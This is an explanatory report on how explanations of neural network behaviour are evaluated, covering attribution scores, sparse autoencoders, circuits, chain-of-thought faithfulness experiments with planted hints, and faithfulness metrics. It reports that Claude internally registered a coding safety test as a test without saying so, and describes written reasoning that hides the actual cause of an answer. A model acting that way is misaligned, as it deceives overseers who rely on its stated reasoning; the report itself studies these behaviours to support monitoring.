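# How explanations of neural network behaviour are evaluated

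## What is being explained, and by what kinds of explanation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts step by step. Developers choose this procedure but not the computation it produces, so they can run a finished network and inspect every number in it without knowing why it gave a particular output. An explanation is an account of why a network produced a given output or shows a given behaviour, and it may consist of words, scores, a diagram or an algorithm.

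Two research fields produce and test explanations of the behaviour of language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Interpretability researchers look for causes inside the network. Researchers who study chain-of-thought faithfulness test whether the reasoning a model writes before answering accurately describes how it reached its answer. In both fields, faithfulness means how closely an explanation matches what produced the behaviour.

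Developers want explanations for debugging. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how readings of the model's internal states led researchers to the cause, which was training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Safety teams want to know what a model's output leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such readings showed signs that the model represented the situation as a test 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote this. In the United States, the law also requires lenders who refuse credit to give applicants specific reasons, and a plausible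 reason that played no part in the decision does not meet this requirement.

### From text to activations to the next token

A language model takes in text and outputs one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The software first splits the input into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

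Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the list at the word "it" can take up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing list instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the step as

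$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the running total just after the attention step. (The equation leaves out a rescaling operation.) The addition matters for everything that follows, because it lets researchers swap out the contribution of one part and leave the others' contributions up to that point in place.

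After the last layer, the network multiplies the list at the final position by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then picks a token. Many experiments always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so that random picking does not cause differences between the runs being compared. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

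A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes, through this same loop, before its final answer. Given the problem 17 × 6, a model might write "10 × 6 = 60", then "7 × 6 = 42", then "60 + 42 = 102". By the time it produces "102", the tokens "60" and "42" are part of its input. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe the written steps as external memory. In their example, an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention module, draws on "Step 4" in the text so far when the model produces "Step 5". This memory helps because one run through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the network can complete before it produces a token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

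A model that writes out a chain of thought still does a lot of computation between tokens, and none of it appears in the text. The chain of thought is therefore one part of the process that leads to the answer, and people also read it as a description of the whole process. Nothing in how the text is generated guarantees that this description is correct.

### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest kind of explanation scores each input word for its influence on the output. For example, if a classifier labels the film review "slow but moving" as positive, a scoring method might give "moving" +0.6 and "slow" −0.2. Saliency methods compute such scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. SHAP, another common method, estimates how much the output changes on average when a word is added to various subsets of the other words. As Barez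 and colleagues point out, the scores identify influential inputs but don't show what the network does with them. Different methods can also give substantially different scores for the same prediction.

To get at what the network does, researchers need units to describe it in. A single number in the activations, or neuron, is the obvious candidate, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features: patterns of activation, usually directions in the space of possible activations, that they take to stand for one concept each. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the patterns and $z$ gives the strength of each. Training in the standard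 version minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second grows with the total strength of the patterns, so minimising it pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The patterns have no labels at first, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a pattern is active and infers the concept. The label is therefore a hypothesis, and many of the patterns may play no causal role in the network.

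A circuit is a connected part of the network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to the researchers' graph, the model first got from Dallas to Texas, an intermediate step it did not write down, and then combined "Texas" with "say a capital" to arrive at Austin.

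Unlike other kinds of explanation, a self-explanation is written by the model under study. It is any account the model gives of its own answer, before or after giving it. For example, a user might ask why the answer was Austin, and the model might reply that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin. That reply comes too late to have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, which is one reason it has its own research field.

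Finally, some methods put internal states into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three of them. The logit lens applies the network's final matrix directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. An activation oracle is a version of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations placed in its prompt. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained. A natural language autoencoder consists of two versions of the model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original.

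Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the last method on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit, and the second line ended in "starving rabbit". The same description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Across the autoencoders in the study, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals, so a description can allow a fairly close reconstruction and still contain false sentences.

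### Why both fields intervene

Each of these explanations, when offered as the reason for an output, is a causal claim, and observing the network run is not enough to test it. For example, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations may recover each word's part of speech with high accuracy even if the later layers never use that information. To find out whether they do, researchers have to alter that information in the activations and see what changes in the later layers or the output.

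Inside a network, the basic intervention is ablation. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with the value from another input, and measures the difference in the output:

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $S$ the component, $\tilde h$ the replacement value, and $M$ some measure of the output of the network $f$, such as the probability of a certain answer. If that probability is 0.8 with the component intact and 0.3 with the replacement, the effect is 0.5. What this effect means depends on the replacement value. Replacing the component's value with zero removes everything it contributed, including what the network needs for any input, and may push the network into a state that no real text would produce. Using a value from a closely matched input removes only what differs between the two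 inputs.

Researchers can also insert a specific concept into a model's activations. In the Anthropic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model then completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the rabbit description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added difference was scaled up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the procedure worked only about half the time. The description had captured something the model used to choose its rhyme, but it may have missed other parts of the plan, or the plan may have had more of its effect at another layer.

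Chain-of-thought researchers often work without access to the internals, so they intervene on the text. They add a sentence to the question, or delete or corrupt the written reasoning, and compare the answers. As with interventions on internals, a changed output shows that the output depended on what was altered, but an unchanged output is weaker evidence that it didn't. Many behaviours have several redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues note, and one can produce the behaviour when another is removed.

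### The professor's hint

An experimenter asks a model, "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth", and the model answers B. When the experimenter adds the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", the model answers C.

The question is invented, but the design is widely used. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) put a sentence of this form before each question, naming an option picked at random from those the model had not chosen. They evaluate only the cases in which the model switches to that option. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a more insistent hint, in which the professor is an expert in the subject and adds that the question is a common one with a well-established answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), every hint points to a wrong option, because a model that chooses the correct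 option may have already known the answer.

When a model switches its answer after a hint is added, under greedy decoding and with the question otherwise identical, the added sentence caused the switch. But a nearly undecided model might also have switched after a neutral sentence. Studies that do not require a switch have less evidence that the hint had an influence. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, count any choice of the hinted option as use of the hint, and they name two possible errors: the model may choose that option for other reasons, or the hint may sway the model without leading it to choose that option. They think the first is rare, since the hinted option accounted for 76 to 87% of all errors, far more than an even spread over the wrong options would give.

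Each kind of explanation would account for the switch in its own terms. The accounts below are hypothetical.

| Kind of explanation | Possible account of the switch from B to C | An intervention that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on input words | "professor" and "C" in the added sentence had the most influence | Replace those words and see whether the answer returns to B |
| Features and circuits | Certain attention heads carry the letter C from the hint to the place where the answer appears | Ablate those heads, using their values from the run without the hint |
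| Written reasoning | "The professor is probably right, so C", or else "Melbourne became the seat of federal government in 1901, so C" | Take the hint away, or keep it and alter the reasoning |
| Internal state in words | As the reasoning begins, the activation represents an expert's preference for C | Edit the description, turn it back into an activation and insert it |

Most of these accounts can be true together. For example, the words in the first row could influence the answer through the heads in the second row. The Melbourne version of the written reasoning is harder to reconcile with the others. Its historical fact is correct, and it reads like a reason, but it leaves out the sentence whose addition changed the answer. Researchers disagree about whether such an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful or only incomplete.

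Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens to examine models in cases like this one, where the written reasoning contained none of the hint's words. At some positions, they found words such as "Stanford" and "professor" among the top five tokens. These positions were often near the word "answer", after words such as "however", or at the start of numbered steps. They chose the positions because they had this property, so the finding does not show how common it is. The logit lens also cannot show that the network used the information.

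To do that, they intervened, using a method that separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. To measure the direct route, they gave the model the question with the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote when there was no hint, and measured how much the probability of C rose. To measure the route through the reasoning, they gave it the original question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. In the Australian example, the model would then see only an argument about the seat of government in 1901, with no mention of the professor. If C still becomes more likely, the professor's hint has affected the answer through the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention it.

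## Faithfulness, and the choices the definition leaves open

The argument about Melbourne leaves out the professor's hint, and whether it is still faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper that much later work builds on, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

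An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons the model never used. They think this may be the worst case. They also conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

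Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

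### Three assumptions and where they fail

Jacovi and Goldberg found many separate tests of faithfulness but no agreed formal definition. They traced the tests to three assumptions, which they stated but did not defend.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. A counterexample is a pair of programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one by adding them in a loop and the other by computing $n(n+1)/2$. Their outputs always agree, but correct explanations of how they work must differ. The assumption is safer for explanations that only identify which inputs matter, since both programs depend on $n$ in the same way.

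Trained networks raise a similar problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can receive contradictory word scores for the same input. The models may work differently, or the scores may be wrong. If the models' predictions also matched, the model assumption would imply that the scores were wrong.

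The assumption is also hard to apply to a model whose output varies from run to run. Suppose a network gives B a probability of 0.7 and C 0.3, and the software picks between them at random. Ten runs might produce B seven times and C three times, although the network did exactly the same computation each time. Because of such variation, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating a single run as definitive evidence. In this simple case, researchers can compare the probabilities instead of the answers, but that is not enough when the model writes a chain of thought first. An early random pick can lead to a different line of reasoning, so two runs may reach their answers in different ways and need different explanations.

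Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, estimated how much this randomness matters. They scored a model's explanations by the share of an observer's wrong predictions that the explanations removed. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 35.6%. Knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would have removed only 77.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

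The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A lender's program might refuse anyone with an income below $30,000, then check everyone else's debts and refuse those who owe more than $10,000. If two applicants each owe $12,000 and have incomes of $29,900 and $30,100, the program refuses the first because of income and the second because of debt. A test that required similar explanations for these two refusals would penalise the correct explanations.

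It is also unclear which inputs count as similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so two prompts that look the same to a person may differ for the model. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) test stability by measuring how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. They observe that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score, so they use stability only alongside a second measure.

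The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The review "not bad" is a counterexample, because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Methods that score input words rely on this assumption, as do tests that delete the highest-scoring words, though Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that language models may still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. The deletion test cannot show whether an explanation that scored those words highly was wrong, or whether the model used them when they were present and relied on something else when they were gone.

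Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass such tests completely. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. A researcher who looks for a counterexample will therefore usually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews, for example, but not for question answering.

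### Three measures that can disagree

Grading explanations in this way requires a measure. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer, proposed two. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to its original answer on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of words that an explanation picks out. Then

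$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $x^{R}$ contains only the words in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains everything else. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the chosen words alone nearly restore the original probability. It has a high comprehensiveness score, because the probability falls a long way without them.

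In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "Superb acting, wonderful music, and not dull" as positive. One explanation picks out "superb" and another picks out "not".

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.90 | |
| Only "superb" | 0.85 | Sufficiency of "superb": 0.05 |
| Only "not" | 0.40 | Sufficiency of "not": 0.50 |
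| Everything except "superb" | 0.86 | Comprehensiveness of "superb": 0.04 |
| Everything except "not" | 0.45 | Comprehensiveness of "not": 0.45 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour different words here, and neither result is a mistake. "Superb" is a much better explanation than "not" when measured by sufficiency, because it is enough for a positive verdict by itself, while "not" means little alone. Comprehensiveness strongly favours "not", because the review describes the film as dull without it. Removing "superb" leaves the verdict positive because "wonderful" is still there.

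DeYoung and colleagues' own results contain milder disagreements. They compared scores based on gradients with scores based on attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different positions. On five of the seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention weights did better on sufficiency, often by small margins. But LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, did best on both measures on six datasets. One of these was film reviews, where attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), so the more plausible scores were less faithful by these measures.

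Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every input a number. It compares the change in output that those numbers predict with the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \left(s(x) - s(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

$\phi$ is the list of scores, $I$ is an alteration to the input, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over the alterations the researcher chooses. Lower values are better. When the alterations are deletions, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the deleted words' scores.

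The choice of alterations partly determines which explanation scores best. In the same review, suppose that deleting "superb" or "wonderful" alone lowers the probability by 0.04, and deleting both lowers it by 0.40. An explanation that scores each word 0.04 has zero infidelity if the researcher deletes one word at a time. If the researcher deletes both together, the scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.08, and the infidelity is $(0.08-0.40)^2 = 0.1024$. An explanation that scores each word 0.20 has zero infidelity on the joint deletion and $(0.20-0.04)^2 = 0.0256$ on the single ones. Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The best possible explanation is the gradient when the alterations are very small changes to one input at a time. With a certain weighting over sets of inputs, it corresponds to the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

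Madsen and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to all three measures. A review reduced to the word "superb" is unlike anything in most classifiers' training data, so the output may show how the network handles unusual text rather than what "superb" contributed to the original. They therefore require a faithful attribution to predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions to be of a kind included in the model's training. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with masked words, so it meets the second requirement when words are masked. Researchers who test other models usually have no such guarantee.

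### One requirement, incompletely specified

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a general account of why such measures disagree. They write each one as a combination of three choices:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

For an explanation $e$ of the output on $x$, the distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ to make, and each comparison supplies an altered input $x'$. The rule $\ell$ assesses the network's response to it. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number, with higher numbers meaning greater faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of them look like this:

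| Measure | Altered input $x'$ | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the chosen words | $s(x') - s(x)$ | Mean (of one comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the chosen words | $s(x) - s(x')$ | Mean (of one comparison) |
| Infidelity | Drawn from the chosen alterations | Minus the squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced by baseline values | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the replaced features' scores | Correlation across the pairs |

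Faithfulness measures can disagree even on an ordinary model. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on-or-off features, in which switching a feature on never lowers the output, and compared three explanations of a single prediction. Each explanation ranked first on a different measure (infidelity, sufficiency or comprehensiveness).

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is one relation between explanation and model, which the general definition specifies incompletely. All eight measures are calculated from the network's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. In the authors' view, this distinguishes them from measures of fairness, whose users often disagree about what fairness is. But the eight measures also differ from two thermometers, which measure the same quantity and may disagree because one is less accurate. The faithfulness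 measures define different quantities, so better measurement would not make them agree.

A separate argument supports this conclusion. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. Highlighting "superb" does not make a definite claim, because it could mean that the word is enough for the verdict, which is true in the example, or that the verdict depends on the word, which is almost false. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim is tested. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had already called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete", and proposed holding an explanation to what people naturally take it to mean.

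The finding that the measures share a standard depends partly on which measures the framework admits. The framework covers only explanations that score or select input features for a single prediction, and only tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs. This excludes tests that retrain the model or alter its internals, including the faithfulness scores that researchers give to circuits. Shanklin and colleagues also set aside the sense of "faithfulness" used in chain-of-thought research. They mention a rival conception, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, but no measure of that kind could be among their eight. Tests limited to inputs and outputs also could not distinguish the two adding programs. The argument is therefore strong for word scores, but it does not settle whether the two fields in this report share one concept.

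### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to the reasons American lenders must give when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state these "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. Congress intended the requirement to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve a later application.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They group the inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They switch the factors one by one from the reference values to the applicant's, record how much each switch changes the score, and average each factor's changes over every possible order. The notice names the factors with the largest average changes.

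Someone has to choose the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each input, although their procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant failed to qualify rather than how they differ from an excellent customer. The official interpretation of the regulations gives two methods as examples. One supports this choice, since it compares the applicant with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The other compares the applicant with all applicants, so the rules favour a profile near the threshold without requiring it.

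It is harder to decide how to credit factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments raise it by 3, and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. When the factors are switched one at a time, whichever member of the pair is switched last receives the whole 4, so each averages 2 across all the orders. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either member of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

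Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail where a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither factor would appear. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes support choosing a reference near the threshold but do not settle how to divide joint effects.

### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

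Because written reasoning can influence the answer it explains, it can be faithful in two senses. It has causal faithfulness if it helped to produce the answer, and explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer. Mayne and colleagues study the second property, whether or not the first holds. (Madsen and colleagues use "causal faithfulness" for something else, the accuracy of an attribution's claims about what an internal variable does.)

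In the imagined exchange where a user asks why the answer was Austin, the reply has only explanatory faithfulness, because it matches the Texas step that researchers found in the model's activations but came after the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses $y \oplus \varepsilon$ for an answer followed by its explanation and $\varepsilon \oplus y$ for a chain of thought followed by its answer.

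Suppose a model screening job applications reacts to an applicant's surname by writing that the applicant lacks experience, then rejects the application because of that sentence. The sentence is causally faithful, because deleting it would change the outcome, but it still misdescribes the decision, which began with the surname.

Jacovi and Goldberg found the same gap in systems with two parts, a selector that picks out some words of a text and a predictor that receives only those words. The selected words can be an unfaithful explanation, although many researchers had considered them faithful by construction because the predictor had no other input. The selector could base its decision on one phrase and pass on a different phrase that leads the predictor to the same decision. It could even encode the decision in the positions of the words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier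 to predict these systems' decisions from the positions alone. On one set of film reviews, it was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented it.

Mayne and colleagues focus on explanatory faithfulness because they expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Explanations would then contribute less to answers, but people would still need them to be true. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer depends on them. But an experiment can test one of these properties without testing the other. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, researchers who alter a chain of thought learn how the model's decision depends on the text, not how the model comes to explain an answer it has already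 given.

Other definitions combine the two properties differently and lead to different verdicts on the argument about Melbourne. *RFEval* (2026) requires the reasoning and the answer to take a consistent position, and at least one of them to change when researchers insert contrary reasoning. The argument could pass, since it supports C and may well influence the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts an explanation cites with those that changed the answer, so leaving out the professor would count against the argument. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires reasoning to disclose every critical cause, which this argument does not do, but allows that incomplete reasoning can still be informative if the answer depends on it.

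## Circuits: does the named part of the network reproduce the behaviour?

Researchers who explain a behaviour with a circuit claim that a small part of the network produces it. They can test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran this test for one grammatical skill of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They found the test too weak on its own and added two more criteria.

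### A circuit for choosing between two names

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the scores are converted to probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

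The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together they find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

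Four more classes of heads complete the circuit. Induction heads, with help from previous token heads, detect the repeated name in another way. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because less confident predictions reduce the training loss when the model is wrong. Backup name mover heads start copying the right name only when the ordinary name movers are disabled.

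To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's signal to the output with the signal it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference changed sharply, they included the head in the circuit. They then used the same method to find the heads that influenced those. They also checked some of the heads' roles separately. When they computed what a name mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

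The MLPs kept running in all these experiments, and the model cannot do the task at all if every MLP after the first layer is removed. The 26 heads therefore explain how attention moves information about the names, but not the rest of the computation.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when researchers disable every head outside $C$, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in the set $K$.

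| Criterion | Requirement | Result for the 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small | 0.46, or 13% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit | Small for random sets and whole classes, but 3.09 for the worst set found |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ in the circuit, some set $K$ of the other heads makes $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ large | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

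The circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance on the faithfulness criterion. The completeness criterion is needed because a circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical parts, and either one alone produces a logit difference of 3. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that part from both the circuit and the network, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the network's stays at 3.

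GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They added the backups to the circuit, then looked for other gaps. Testing every set $K$ would take too long, so they tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The search found the gap of 3.09, which is almost as large as the difference between the working model and one with no preference between the names. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

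Minimality needs the set $K$ for the same reason. In the network with two identical parts, removing a component from one part changes nothing unless the other part is also removed. The criterion is lenient because researchers may choose whichever $K$ makes a head look important. Even so, some heads contributed little.

Faithfulness alone establishes little. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup and negative name movers, among others, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete than the full one, but both did about equally badly under the search for the worst set to remove.

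Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by discarding duplicates, a second mention of Mary should lead to more errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

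Researchers still use the task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but it is so well known that it is less suitable for testing AI systems that search for circuits automatically. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit by referring to published reports and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

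### What it means to disable a component

As with any ablation, these scores depend on the replacement value. A name mover head's output contains at least two pieces of information (that a name comes next and which name it is), and different replacements remove different parts.

| Replacement | What the head's output loses | The question for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: all zeros | Everything | Can it work out that a name comes next and choose the right one? |
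| Mean ablation: the average over many sentences with three unrelated names | Which name it is | Given that a name comes next, can it choose the right one? |
| Resample ablation: the value from one such sentence | Which name it is, with information about an unrelated name in its place | Can it choose the right one while the other heads carry information from a different sentence? |

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and took the averages from sentences with three different names. In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved information about the repetition, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect.

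Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in such a test. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and at which word positions to ablate them. They also choose whether to destroy the information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

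They then retested the 26-head circuit. Its score rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%, compared with 87% in the original test. The combination that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

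The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3.3/4.1, or about 80%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of increase on the real data. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many individual sentences.

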